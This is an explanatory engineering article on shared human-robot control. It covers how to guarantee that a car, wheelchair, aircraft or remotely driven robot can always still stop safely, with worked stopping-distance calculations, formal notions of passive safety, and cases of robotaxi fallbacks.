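# Shared Human-Robot Control That Keeps a Safe Stop Always Possible

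## What shared control is and why a stop must stay possible

In shared control, a person and an automatic system both influence the motion of one machine at the same time. The person, called the operator, may sit in the machine or far away from it. The automatic system, or automation, can assist, change or override the operator's commands. Engineers have applied shared control to cars, surgical robots, aircraft and wheelchairs. For any such machine that is able to stop, a basic safety requirement is that it can still stop from its current state without a collision. This stopping requirement constrains both the automation and the operator.

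In shared control the human and the computer are active together, while in traded control they take turns. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) takes this distinction from Sheridan and Verplank's early work on undersea robots. Adaptive cruise control is traded control, since the driver hands over the task of following the car ahead and takes it back when the system reaches its limits. Researchers use these terms loosely, and *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020), a much-used review for cars, swaps the two definitions.

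The most familiar example of shared control is a car that corrects its driver. A motor on the steering column adds a turning force towards the middle of the lane, which the driver can feel and push against. Abbink and colleagues describe an accelerator pedal that works on the same principle. Sensors measure the gap to the car ahead, and the pedal applies a force to the driver's foot that depends on the gap.

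Researchers have studied shared control of powered wheelchairs since the 1990s. In *CoNav Chair*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a commercial chair with a laser scanner, a camera and motion sensors, and blended the user's joystick input with a path that the automation plans on a map. Twenty-one people without impairments drove it through a narrow corridor under manual, shared and fully automatic control. Shared control produced significantly fewer collisions. This is encouraging, but the riders were not the chair's intended users, and a statistical reduction in collisions in one corridor does not guarantee that the chair will avoid them.

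The third machine is a vehicle whose operator sits at a desk elsewhere, watches camera images and sends steering and speed commands over a radio link. Remote operation is a standard application of shared control. *TC Leadership*, a page from the shared control committee of the engineering society IEEE SMC, lists it with driving, flying and wheelchairs. The camera images reach the operator late and may stop arriving altogether. If the link fails at speed, only the onboard automation can stop the vehicle.

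### Adding commands and checking commands

An engineer can connect a person and an automated system to one machine in two basic ways, and the choice considerably affects what the engineer can guarantee.

In one arrangement the commands add up. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, write it for an aircraft as u = y_h + y_a, where u is the total command to the machine, y_h the human's part and y_a the automation's. Reviews of car steering more often show a weighted sum. In Wang and colleagues' version,

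u = λu_h + (1 − λ)u_c,

with u_h from the driver, u_c from the automation and λ a weight between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the driver has full control, at λ = 0 the automation has it, and designers may fix the weight or let it vary. The addition can take place on the steering wheel itself, where driver and motor both apply force and each meets the other's effort directly. It can also take place behind the wheel, in electronics that mix two steering angles. Abbink and colleagues prefer the wheel, because mixing behind it hides the automation's activity from the driver unless the designer adds some feedback.

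Adding the driver's and the automation's commands makes cooperation smooth but can prevent a safe stop. Suppose a driver mistakes the pedals near an obstacle and commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², while the automation commands full braking at 8 m/s². With equal weights, the car brakes at 3 m/s² and collides if only full braking would have been enough. Reducing the driver's weight to zero in time would prevent the collision, but the system would have to determine when to do so.

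The other arrangement puts the commands in series. The operator's command goes first to the automation, which passes it on if it is safe and changes it if it is not. A component that does this is called a safety filter. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical rule, which is to choose, from the commands that keep the machine safe, the one closest to what the user asked for. Far from any obstacle, this is the user's own command. In the case of the mistaken pedal, it is full braking, whichever pedal the driver presses. The arrangement needs an electronic link between the operator's control and the motors or brakes. Joystick wheelchairs and remotely driven vehicles already have this link, but cars have it only in part.

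Giving the automation the final command also carries risk. Uzun and Yildiz point to the Boeing 737 MAX, in which a fixed allocation of authority and faulty sensor data led to repeated unwanted interventions and catastrophe. They propose filtering the automation's command rather than the operator's, and the assistance can always be switched off, leaving the pilot in charge. This approach assumes a well-trained pilot who can keep the aircraft stable unaided. That assumption does not hold for a wheelchair user with poor hand control or a remote driver whose screen has frozen, so their machines need a fallback that works without them.

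### A car and a wall

The idea of a possible stop becomes exact with four terms, and a car driving straight at a wall is enough to introduce them.

The *state* is the set of quantities that determine what the car can do next. On a straight road, these are its distance to the wall and its speed. The *command* is what the driver or the automation can choose at this moment, which here is any acceleration between full braking and full throttle. The state cannot change instantly, because commands change the speed over time and the speed then changes the distance.

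Now suppose the car is 5 m from the wall at 50 km/h. It has not yet collided, so its contact sensors detect nothing and it has not broken a rule that forbids collisions. But it can no longer stop before the wall. With good brakes on a dry road, at a deceleration of 8 m/s², it needs about 12 m to stop from that speed (the distance is v²/2a, for speed v and deceleration a). Even if the driver now brakes fully, the car hits the wall at about 38 km/h. Its last chance to stop was roughly half a second earlier, when it was still 12 m from the wall.

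"Not colliding now" is therefore too weak a condition, especially at higher speeds. At 25 km/h the same car needs only 3 m to stop, well within the 5 m available, but doubling the speed multiplies the stopping distance by four. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of an online robotics textbook, illustrates the problem with a robot travelling at 100 km/h, 2 m from a large wall. He notes that at low speeds, the states where a collision is unavoidable are nearly the same as the states where the robot is already colliding. A crude rule can therefore be enough for a slow machine, but experience with slow machines is a poor guide to fast ones.

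For the stopping requirement, the *safe set* is the set of all states from which a stop is still possible. It is smaller than the set of states without a collision. For example, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h 5 m from an obstacle has not collided, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer stop in time. At 25 km/h, it could still stop within that distance, so its state would be in both sets.

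An *invariant* is a condition that, once true, stays true for as long as the system runs. "The car can still stop before the wall" can be made an invariant, because full braking keeps it true from every state in the safe set. The car's margin is the distance to the wall minus the distance it needs to stop. Under full braking both distances shrink at the same rate, so the margin stays constant. Any gentler command reduces it. "The car has not hit anything" is not an invariant under free driving, because the driver can make it false and may be unable to prevent a collision by the time the danger is plain. Control engineers call a set of states a controlled invariant set if, from every state in it, some permitted command keeps the machine inside. They call the set robust if this holds for every disturbance within stated bounds, such as a range of gusts or gradients.

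If a filter checks commands ten times a second and the driver keeps asking for a steady 50 km/h, the car covers 1.4 m between checks. At 14 m from the wall, the filter can pass the command on, because the car will have 12.6 m left at the next check and needs 12.1 m to stop. At that next check, the same command would leave only 11.2 m, so the filter brakes instead, and the car stops about half a metre from the wall. (Real brakes take time to build up force, so braking would have to start farther from the wall.) The filter intervenes while the car can still stop, because after one more interval of the driver's command it no longer could.

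For the same reason, the requirement has to hold at every moment. A machine that leaves the safe set, even for a tenth of a second, by definition cannot avoid the collision by braking, and it may have no other way to avoid it either. The operator's next command is unknown, so the automation cannot rely on a helpful command to follow an unhelpful one. Instead, it can let each command through only if a safe stop will still be possible afterwards. If a safe stop is possible at the start, it then remains possible after every command, whatever sequence the operator gives.

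### Why the fallback is a stop

A driver about to hit something can often swerve, and LaValle notes that a robot moving on a plane, rather than along a line, can escape small obstacles the same way. The stopping requirement ignores such escapes, so it forbids some states from which the robot could have manoeuvred to safety. Engineers accept this loss mostly because they need to know less to ensure a stop than to ensure an escape.

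Swerving requires a free lane, grip for turning, and a forecast of what other traffic will do during and after the manoeuvre, while stopping requires the machine's own braking ability and free space along one short path. From 50 km/h, at the deceleration used above, a stop takes 1.7 seconds. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, argues that a robot must in general reason over an infinite time ahead, since a collision it cannot avoid may lie arbitrarily far in the future. Among fixed obstacles, however, he argues that looking ahead by the stopping time is enough.

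That exception holds because a car at rest with its brakes on can stay at rest, so there is no later motion to examine. LaValle gives the example of a car that cannot reverse and has driven into a dead-end alley. It must eventually hit something if it keeps moving, but it can stop and stay there unharmed. He also describes a small aeroplane in a cave of branching corridors. Because the plane cannot stop in the air, a collision may already be unavoidable from every state inside the cave, and also from states outside it where the plane can no longer avoid flying in. An aeroplane's fallback must therefore be a motion it can continue indefinitely, which is much harder to certify.

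One safe future course is enough to show that a state is not doomed, whereas showing that it is doomed requires ruling out every possible course. A stop is also a practical choice for that one course, because a computer can calculate it in advance and check it quickly.

Stopping does not always prevent a collision when other objects are moving. In Fraichard's one-dimensional example, an object approaches the robot at constant speed. If the robot only stops, the object hits it, so the robot must then reverse until it matches the object's speed. Many engineers settle for a weaker guarantee called passive safety, which means that the machine is at rest whenever a collision occurs. Stopping is a good fallback because it requires little foresight, but the machine can come to rest in a bad place, such as a level crossing or the fast lane of a motorway.

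### From admissible velocities to safety filters

The rule entered practical robotics in the 1990s, with machines that had no operator. *The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1997) reports driving the mobile robot RHINO among people at up to 95 cm/s. Their conference paper from the year before, *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (1996), describes the method. The robot considers only "admissible" velocities, those that put it on a path along which it can still stop safely. It then picks the one with the best score, which combines progress towards the goal, forward speed and distance to the next obstacle. RHINO later worked as a guide in a museum in Bonn.

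The method treats every object as stationary. Fraichard found that another popular method of the time did the same, and that a third allowed for moving objects but ignored collisions beyond a fixed time ahead. Robots using each of the three methods had run in crowded places without noticeable trouble. He suggested, as a deliberate provocation, that this was because people had avoided the robots. His conjecture is hard to test from the record, but it gives reason not to treat a trouble-free history as proof that a method is safe.

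In *Inevitable collision states*, Fraichard and Asama (2004) defined such a state as one from which a collision eventually occurs no matter what the system does, taking into account the system's dynamics and any fixed or moving obstacles. Mathematicians had been studying a similar question since the 1970s in viability theory, which concerns the starting states from which a system can stay within given limits. The 2004 definition established what motion safety should mean but left open how to compute these states. LaValle calls the region they form too complicated to compute in ordinary motion planning. Keeping a known stop available avoids the need to compute the region exactly, but it also rules out some states that are in fact safe.

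Safety filters applied the idea to systems whose commands come from an untrusted source. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the same problem as the wall example, in which actions that break no rule today can lead to states where failure is unavoidable. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, by Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), names both learned controllers and people as possible untrusted sources, and uses driver assistance as its test case. *Safety with Agency* (2025) applies a filter to a racing driver and tries to alter the driver's actions as little as possible. RHINO's method would become shared control with commands in series if it still allowed only commands that leave a stop available, but chose among them by closeness to the operator's command instead of by the robot's score.

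To build such a system, an engineer first has to state who must be able to stop, the machine alone or also the people and vehicles around it, and under which assumptions about brakes, sensors and other traffic. The engineer then calculates the states from which a stop is possible, which for a real vehicle involves much more than a distance and a speed. Both the filter that corrects the operator's commands and the planner that proposes its own motions use the result. Remote operation needs separate treatment because the vehicle has to stop safely without the operator. All these measures limit speed and freedom of movement, so the engineer must measure how much the rules forbid needlessly and try to reduce it. Finally, the engineer must check outside the model whether the guarantee holds on the physical machine and how operators behave when the machine does not do what they asked.

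## Stating who must be able to stop, and under which assumptions

"A stop is always possible" does not specify who must be able to stop the machine. When the operator's push and the automation's push add together, the operator can help the automation brake, let go, or push the other way, and the states from which the machine can stop differ in each case. The statement also does not specify whom the stop protects or whether the manoeuvre can safely end at a standstill. A designer who leaves any of these choices unstated can prove a theorem that does not cover the accident it was meant to rule out.

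### The operator as adversary, absent or helper

Matni and Oishi (2009), in *Reachability analysis for continuous systems under shared control*, gave the three cases exact definitions. They describe the machine by x′ = f(x, u_c, u_h), which means that the state x changes at a rate that depends on the state itself, the automation's input u_c and the human's input u_h. U_c and U_h are the ranges of input available to each, and C is the set of states within the limits, such as positions short of a wall. A state belongs to the *invariant set* if

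∀u_h ∈ U_h ∃u_c ∈ U_c such that x(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ 0.

For every (∀) operator action, there is (∃) an automation response that keeps the machine within the limits permanently. Control engineers call a set of states with this property a robust controlled invariant set, and here they treat the operator as the disturbance.

The *user-invariant set* has the same formula with a smaller range of operator inputs in place of U_h. If that range contains only zero, the operator has let go of the controls. For the *user-assisted-invariant set* the condition becomes

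∃(u_h, u_c) ∈ U_UAI × U_c such that x(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ 0,

where U_UAI is the range of help that the designer expects from the operator. "For every" has gone. It is enough that some pair of inputs works, and the operator has to supply half of it.

Matni and Oishi illustrate the difference with a machine on a straight line. It is at position 4 and moves at speed 3. It must not pass position 5, so it has 1 unit of room. The automation brakes with its full strength of 3, and the operator can add or subtract up to 3. The stopping distance is v²/2a, as for the car and the wall.

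| What the operator does | Net braking | Distance needed | Outcome from position 4 | Last position from which a stop works at speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes forward with 2 | 1 | 4.5 | Passes the limit | 0.5 |
| Lets go | 3 | 1.5 | Passes the limit | 3.5 |
| Brakes with 3 | 6 | 0.75 | Stops at 4.75 | 4.25 |

Suppose a machine reaches a state from which it will stay within its limit only if the operator helps. A designer who assumes a helpful operator will count that state as safe, but the machine will run past the limit if the operator has fallen asleep.

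Assuming the worst of the operator can make a stop impossible to guarantee once the machine is moving. If the operator in the example pushes forward with the full 3, the two inputs cancel and the machine keeps moving at constant speed. No amount of room is then enough, so the invariant set contains only states in which the machine is already at rest. Matni and Oishi remark that treating the operator as a disturbance often leaves the set empty. They don't survey cases to support "often", but the cancellation will occur on any machine whose operator can apply as large an input as its automation.

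Their remedy is to limit how hard the imagined adversary can push. In the example, the limit is two-thirds of the operator's strength, which gives the push of 2. In their main case, an aircraft on approach to landing, it is a quarter of the range the pilot can command, which they consider reasonable for normal conditions. This gives a usable set, but nothing prevents the pilot from exceeding the limit, and a bound drawn from normal flying is least reliable in an emergency. The accident that prompted their work was such an emergency. It began when a crew switched the aircraft into a semi-automatic mode by mistake. When the pilots then tried to abort the landing by pitching up, the aircraft climbed too fast and stalled.

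For that reason, Matni and Oishi calculate several nested sets of states instead of relying on a single bound. They call a state safe if the automation can cope with a bounded input from the operator, marginally safe if it can cope only when the operator lets go, and recoverably safe if the operator has to help. A display shows the crew which level they are in and what they may or must do. The method does not filter the operator's commands, so the crew can still move to a worse level.

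A filter avoids most of this difficulty because the operator's command is only a request. Chaubey and colleagues aim for safety regardless of the user's input, which is possible because their automation sits between the joystick and the motors. Suppose that in the example the operator's 3 units also come from a motor, and that the automation commands both motors. It can then brake with all 6 units whatever the operator requests, so the state that needed the operator's help becomes safe without it, even though the machine, its speed and its distance from the limit are the same. If the operator's 3 units come from a hand on a steering wheel, the automation cannot command them, and the cancellation remains possible.

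A filter's guarantee "regardless of the user's input" covers only the inputs that pass through the filter. A wheelchair user can bypass it by releasing a mechanical clutch, and a safety driver can bypass it by pressing an override button. The aircraft crew's mistaken choice of mode was also an input. An engineer who writes ∀u_h therefore needs to list every lever, switch and mode that u_h includes.

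The order of the quantifiers also matters. "For every operator input there is an automation input" lets the automation choose after it sees what the operator does. "There is an automation input that works for every operator input" is stronger, because the automation has to choose before seeing the operator's input. Matni and Oishi write their definition in the weaker order but calculate in the stronger one, where at each instant the automation chooses first and the operator then does the worst that the bound permits. The order makes no difference in the example, because the inputs add and full braking is the best choice against any push, but it does matter for a filter that receives the operator's command late or a fallback that has to run after the radio link has failed.

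A stopping requirement could also avoid relying on the automation. Uzun and Yildiz, who filter the automation's commands, calculate the limits on its assistance from a second model in which the operator flies unassisted. Their limits concern the pilot's workload, not collisions, but an engineer could similarly require that, with u_c = 0, some operator input stops the machine in time. Like their filter, this requirement would suit only machines whose operator can be relied on.

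### Whom the stop protects

No vehicle can guarantee that a collision will never happen. *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* (Maček, Vasquez and colleagues, 2009) explains that this would require the unlimited foresight Fraichard described, while real sensors cover a limited area and forecasts are valid for a limited period. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) reaches the same conclusion for a robot with a restricted view among unknown moving objects. Both papers therefore use a weaker guarantee that the machine can meet.

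*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) sets out four such promises and uses a computer program that checks mathematical proofs to show that suitable controllers keep them. It counts a robot as safe if the robot can never be at fault in a collision, so each promise comes with an assumption about everybody else. In the table, p_r and v_r are the robot's position and speed, p_o and v_o are those of the obstacle (the other object), and ‖p_r − p_o‖ is the distance between them. The arrow means "if … then".

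| Notion | What the robot guarantees | Formula | What it assumes about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches a stationary object | ‖p_r − p_o‖ > 0 | They never move (v_o = 0) |
| Passive safety | It touches nothing while it is moving | v_r ≠ 0 → ‖p_r − p_o‖ > 0 | They never exceed a known speed V |
| Passive friendly safety | Passive safety, and once it has stopped, others still have room to stop | Passive safety, and v_r = 0 → ⟨obstacle⟩(‖p_r − p_o‖ > 0 and v_o = 0) | Speed at most V, braking at least b_o, reaction time at most τ |
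| Passive orientation safety | It touches nothing while it is moving, except an object that came from outside its view while it stayed within that view | v_r ≠ 0 → (‖p_r − p_o‖ > 0, or the object was not visible and β < γ) | Speed at most V, and those outside its view keep clear of it |

Static safety holds the robot solely responsible for any collision, since the obstacles it covers, such as walls, do not move. It suits a wheelchair in an empty corridor but does not protect a nurse who steps out of a doorway.

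Passive safety allows other objects to move as they like below the speed V, even straight at the robot, but requires the robot to be at rest by the time they reach it. If everyone followed this rule there would be no collisions, because a collision needs at least one moving party. Against a careless or hostile party, the rule ensures only that the robot is not moving when they collide. Maček and colleagues call a state passively safe if at least one braking manoeuvre from it stays free of collision until the vehicle is at rest. They check this against a forecast of where each object will go, while Mitsch and colleagues use only the bound V. A forecast lets the vehicle move more freely, but the guarantee fails if an object departs from its forecast.

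The main objection to passive safety is that it lets a robot or vehicle stop where others cannot avoid hitting it. Maček and colleagues, who defined passive safety, give the example of a vehicle that drives onto a railway track. Passive safety permits this if the vehicle can come to rest before the train arrives, even though the train cannot brake in time and hits it. Mitsch and colleagues raise the same objection about robots. The problem arises because the formula for passive safety begins with "if the robot is moving", so a robot at rest satisfies it wherever it stands.

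Passive friendly safety fixes this by also accounting for the other party's stop. In Maček and colleagues' version, the braking manoeuvre must stay collision-free for the robot's own braking time plus the longest braking time of any moving object nearby. If a wheelchair needs 1 second to stop and the slowest-braking car needs 4, the manoeuvre has to stay clear for 5 seconds. Mitsch and colleagues express the requirement with the angle brackets in the table, which mean that the other party has at least one course of action that ends with it at rest and no contact. The complete requirement therefore combines two quantifiers, since for every choice the robot makes, the other party must have some choice that avoids a collision. If the other party does not make that choice, it is to blame for the collision.

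Passive friendly safety requires the robot to know more than passive safety does. The robot needs a lower bound on other people's braking power and an upper bound on their reaction time, and it has to assume that they want to avoid a collision. A delivery robot that assumes cars brake as they would with good tyres on a dry road will leave them too little room in the rain. A robot at rest is always passively safe, but it is not friendly if someone switches it on just in front of an approaching car. Mitsch and colleagues therefore had to add a minimum distance to their starting conditions before they could prove passive friendly safety.

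Passive orientation safety relaxes passive safety for robots that cannot see in every direction. Under passive safety, an object close behind the robot can force it to stop, even if it could have driven away along a free curve. Under orientation safety, the robot is responsible only for what it can see, and whoever comes from behind is responsible for a collision from behind. In return, the robot must always be able to stop within the area it saw when it chose its path. In the formula, γ is the angular width of that view and β is how far the robot has since turned along its curve, so β < γ means that it has not driven beyond what it saw. Mitsch and colleagues recommend it for structured places such as roads with lanes. Elsewhere it can fail, because two robots side by side, each with a narrow view to the front, can collide when their paths cross, and responsibility for the collision can be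 shifted from either robot to the other.

These proofs concern robots without an operator, but they transfer well to shared control with a filter. Mitsch and colleagues proved that every command that passes a certain test is safe, so either a program or an operator can pick it. The safety condition then covers every possible operator command (∀u_h), and the engineer chooses which of the four assumptions applies to the people outside the machine.

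### When standing still is not a safe end

All four notions require nothing more of a machine once it has stopped. In spring 2026, more than 100 robotaxis of the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), some passengers were afraid to get out because their taxi was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The police reported no injuries. A taxi stopped in that lane satisfies passive safety and may well satisfy passive friendly safety too, since drivers who pay attention and keep their distance have room to brake. But a driver who is distracted or following too closely could still hit the taxi, and passengers who get out and walk could be hit by passing traffic.

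A stop can also do harm when there is no risk of a collision. In December 2025 a substation fire cut power to more than a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo's cars followed the standard rule and treated each dead signal as a four-way stop, but several stayed stopped at the same junctions and traffic jammed. One car that waits too long is only a nuisance, but a requirement written for a single vehicle cannot express the risk that a fleet waiting at once blocks an ambulance.

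Regulators have named the end state of a fallback but have not yet fully defined it. In a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, a vehicle that cannot continue brings itself to a stop in a condition of reduced risk. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method of validation. A draft amendment to the global technical regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", which emphasises the vehicle's end state. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal on the reporting of failures, pointed out that the text did not define an unsafe stop location. A manufacturer would not have had to report a vehicle that reached its mitigated risk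 condition in such a place. Engineers therefore have to write their own definition of a safe end state.

This is a small mathematical change: the engineer defines a set T of acceptable end states and requires the fallback to finish in T, rather than only requiring the machine to come to rest. T must be a controlled invariant set, meaning that from any state in T, some permitted command keeps the machine in T. For an indoor wheelchair, T can contain every state at rest, while for a road vehicle the engineer can exclude stops on level crossings, at junctions and in the lanes of a fast road.

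The practical consequences are larger. A vehicle may then enter a level crossing only if it can clear the far side, and while it is on the rails its fallback is to drive on. Unlike braking, this requires a working motor and free space beyond the crossing. On a motorway, a fallback that ends on the hard shoulder requires everything that a swerve does. An end state helps only if the machine can still reach it after the failure that triggers the fallback. The Wuhan police gave no details of the malfunction, so outsiders cannot tell whether the taxis could still have reached the roadside.

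Ranking the end states makes sense. The automation tries to reach the roadside, stops in the slow lane if it cannot, and stops where it is as a last resort. The engineer should state that the automation guarantees only a stop in place under every fault that leaves the brakes working, because readers will otherwise assume the guarantee covers reaching the roadside.

An aeroplane cannot come to rest in flight. Matni and Oishi use the limits of the flight envelope, the range of motion in which the aircraft flies properly. In their landing example, the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) must stay between −11.5 and 11.5 degrees, and the flight path must stay within 13.3 degrees of level. They also limit how fast the nose may rise or fall. An aircraft that stays within these limits does not stall. However, their model leaves out altitude, so the aircraft could satisfy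 every condition and still fly into a hillside. A complete end state would also require clear airspace, for instance in a holding pattern above the terrain, and would last only as long as the fuel.

### Choosing a requirement and writing it down

All these choices fit into one formula. A state x satisfies the stopping requirement if

∃π ∈ Π ∀u_h ∈ U_h ∀d ∈ D: no forbidden contact occurs, and the machine ends in T.

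Here π is a fallback that the automation can carry out, Π is the set of fallbacks available to it, and d covers all other uncertainty, such as tyre grip and pedestrian movement. U_h is the full range of inputs if the operator is an adversary, and contains only zero if the operator is absent. If the operator is a helper, u_h is moved to the left and placed with π under "there is". "Forbidden contact" stands for one of the four notions, and passive friendly safety also requires that others can still stop.

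An engineer can fill in the formula in this order:

1. Trace the path from the operator's controls to the motors and brakes, with every override and mode switch. Where the automation has the last word, use the full range for U_h. Where forces add up, measure how hard an operator can push, and calculate whether any moving state remains.
2. List what the machine could hit or be hit by, and choose a notion for each group. Static safety is enough for walls. People on foot need at least passive safety, and crossing traffic that cannot stop quickly needs the friendly kind. Orientation safety is defensible for vehicles that follow in the same lane.
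3. Name the end states, rank them, and note for each which parts of the machine have to work.
4. Give every assumption a number and a source. Mitsch and colleagues need the weakest braking, the strongest acceleration, the longest delay before the controller reacts and the highest speed of others, and they add a largest error in measured position where the sensors are inexact. Without a limit on the delay no robot is safe, because its controller might never run.
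5. For each assumption, name the person or organisation that keeps it true, the sign by which the machine can notice that it has failed, and what the machine does then.

Choosing the numbers takes some judgement. A bound on braking can be the minimum in the brake manufacturer's specification or the value that the current road surface allows. Assuming stronger braking permits more speed, as long as the assumption holds. Mitsch and colleagues also warn that a bound that holds only with a certain probability makes the guarantee probabilistic too. No proof can show that the model is realistic, so the fifth step matters as much as the theorem.

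A remotely driven shuttle on a factory site with people on foot and one railway crossing might have the following requirement, with illustrative figures: "From every state it enters, the shuttle can come to rest outside the crossing, using only its onboard automation, without touching anything while it moves. This holds for every command or loss of command from the operator, for people who move at up to 2 m/s, for braking of at least 4 m/s² and for a delay of at most 0.2 seconds." The operator is modelled as an adversary so that the requirement also covers a frozen screen or a dropped joystick, not because anyone expects malice. Outside the crossing, people on foot get passive safety, which means that the shuttle won't touch them while it is moving but may stop in their way. This is tolerable because a walker can usually step round a stationary shuttle. The requirement is stricter for the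 train, because the shuttle must not stop in its path.

The stated assumptions also determine who is responsible for a collision. If the shuttle hits someone while it is moving and every assumption held, the fault lies with whoever designed or built the automation. The maintenance department is responsible for the assumed 4 m/s², and the operator is responsible for delivering the goods but not for preventing collisions. A cyclist who crosses the yard at 6 m/s exceeds the assumed limit of 2 m/s, so a collision with the cyclist would not contradict the proof. Responsibility would lie with the person who wrote down that limit and the site manager who let bicycles in, so the document should name both.

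## Calculating the states from which a stop is still possible

Besides a written requirement, a controller needs a way to check whether the machine can still stop from its current state. When the machine is driving straight at something, the controller can compare the gap ahead with a single distance. Mitsch and colleagues derive this distance for each of their notions of safety, using only school physics. Machines that steer hard, slide or swing need more demanding methods, which calculate a whole set of safe states in advance.

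### The stopping distance, term by term

Suppose a remote operator drives a delivery robot along a hospital corridor at v = 2 m/s. The brakes slow the robot at a rate of at least b = 2 m/s², the motor can accelerate it at no more than A = 1 m/s², and the controller makes a new decision at least once every ε = 0.1 seconds.

If the robot brakes now, it stops after v/b seconds, here 1 second. Its speed falls evenly from v to zero and averages v/2, so the robot travels v²/(2b), here 1 m, while braking.

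But the controller may have just let a command through, and it cannot revise that decision until the next cycle. In the worst case the command was full acceleration. During the cycle the robot then covers Aε²/2 + εv, about 0.2 m, and it ends the cycle at 2.1 m/s. It has to brake off the extra speed as well. Each metre of full acceleration adds 2A to the square of the speed and each metre of braking removes 2b, so every metre covered during the cycle costs a further A/b metres of braking. In total the cycle adds

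(A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv),

or 0.31 m. The robot therefore needs 1.31 m in front of a wall.

A person walking towards the robot at up to V = 1.5 m/s also closes the gap. The robot takes up to ε + (v + Aε)/b = 1.15 seconds to come to rest, and the person can cover 1.725 m in that time. Passive safety, under which the robot must be at rest before anyone reaches it, therefore requires a gap of 3.03 m.

In the next case, a porter pushing a heavy bed at the same speed replaces the walker. The porter notices the robot after τ = 1 second and can slow the bed at b_o = 2 m/s². The bed rolls τV = 1.5 m before the porter reacts and V²/(2b_o) = 0.56 m while it slows. Passive friendly safety adds room for both distances so that the porter can stop too.

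| What uses up the gap | Term | Distance (m) | Total so far (m) | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking from the present speed | v²/(2b) | 1.0 | 1.00 | |
| One control cycle at full acceleration | (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) | 0.3075 | 1.31 | Static safety |
| The other party's approach until the robot is at rest | V(v/b + (A/b + 1)ε) | 1.725 | 3.03 | Passive safety |
| The other party's own reaction and braking | V²/(2b_o) + τV | 2.0625 | 5.10 | Passive friendly safety |

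Only 1.31 m of the 5.10 m comes from the robot's own motion, so stronger brakes have a limited effect. Doubling b to 4 m/s² shortens the static distance by 42 per cent but the friendly distance by only 26 per cent.

The derivation assumes a straight line, which is the worst case because a robot on a curve never gets farther from its starting point than the length of its path. Mitsch and colleagues proved that the distances are also sufficient on circular arcs. To simplify the proof's arithmetic, they measure the gap separately along two axes and require the larger of the two measurements to exceed the safe distance. An obstacle diagonally ahead may therefore have to be up to 1.4 times as far away. They also proved a version in which each obstacle has its own top speed, so the robot can keep 1.31 m from a wall and 3.03 m from a walker at the same time.

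### Why the invariant is simpler than the test

The condition that must hold at every moment is shorter than the sums in the table. For a wall it is

gap > v²/(2b),

and for moving people it is gap > v²/(2b) + Vv/b whenever the robot is moving. With the same figures, these come to 1 m and 2.5 m. Neither contains A or ε, because the condition needs to ensure only that braking now would work. Full braking then keeps the condition true, as it did for the car and the wall.

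Before letting the robot accelerate, the controller applies the longer test, which checks that the invariant will still hold when the next decision is due. If the robot is 1.3075 m from the wall and accelerates fully for one cycle, it travels 0.205 m and has 1.1025 m left. At its new speed of 2.1 m/s, it needs 2.1²/4 = 1.1025 m to stop, which is exactly the distance left. Between 1 m and 1.31 m from the wall, the robot can still stop but must not accelerate fully.

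A controller that uses only this test has to brake at full strength whenever full acceleration would be unsafe, which is unpleasant for a passenger and wears out the machine. Mitsch and colleagues avoid this by replacing A with the acceleration a that the robot would actually use. Coasting (a = 0) then needs 1.20 m, gentle braking at 1 m/s² needs 1.10 m, and full braking needs 1 m, the same distance the invariant requires. If the chosen braking would stop the robot before the cycle ends, the calculation must end at that moment, because braking does not make the robot reverse. The distance needed is then −v²/(2a) for the robot's own travel plus −Vv/a for the person's approach, both positive because a is negative.

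### If the operator has to brake

The 0.1 seconds in the example is a controller's delay. If the automation only sounds a warning and the operator has to brake, the robot continues at constant speed for the 1.5 seconds that the operator takes to react. It covers 3 m before the brakes act and 1 m afterwards. The total of 4.0 m is three times the distance that the automation needs for the same wall. If a person is walking towards the robot, they cover 3.75 m in the 2.5 seconds that the robot takes to stop, so the warning has to come when they are 7.75 m apart.

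Assuming constant speed is also optimistic, because an operator who has not noticed the wall may still be pushing the joystick forward. With full acceleration during the 1.5 seconds, the cycle term grows to 6.2 m and the robot needs 7.2 m to stop. In many corridors the robot's cameras cannot see that far, so a robot that relies on the operator to brake has to drive much more slowly.

### Friction, slope, load and sensor error

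All these distances depend on values such as b = 2 m/s², which holds only for a particular floor and load. When the floor or load varies, the safe approach is to use the worst value within stated bounds.

Mitsch and colleagues model a slippery floor with a factor Δ_a between 0 and 1 and replace the braking deceleration b with bΔ_a. They leave the maximum acceleration A unchanged, because a robot may accelerate on good ground and reach the slippery patch just as it has to brake. On a downhill slope at angle θ, gravity reduces the braking deceleration by g·sin θ and increases the acceleration by the same amount. If the brakes can supply only a fixed force, a load that adds a quarter to the robot's mass reduces its deceleration by a fifth. If the tyres' grip is the limit, load matters little, since grip rises roughly in proportion to weight.

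The controller assumes the worst-case sensor error. It adds the largest position error Δ_p to the required distance and replaces the measured speed v̂ with v̂ + Δ_v, where Δ_v is the largest speed error. The table applies such bounds to the delivery robot.

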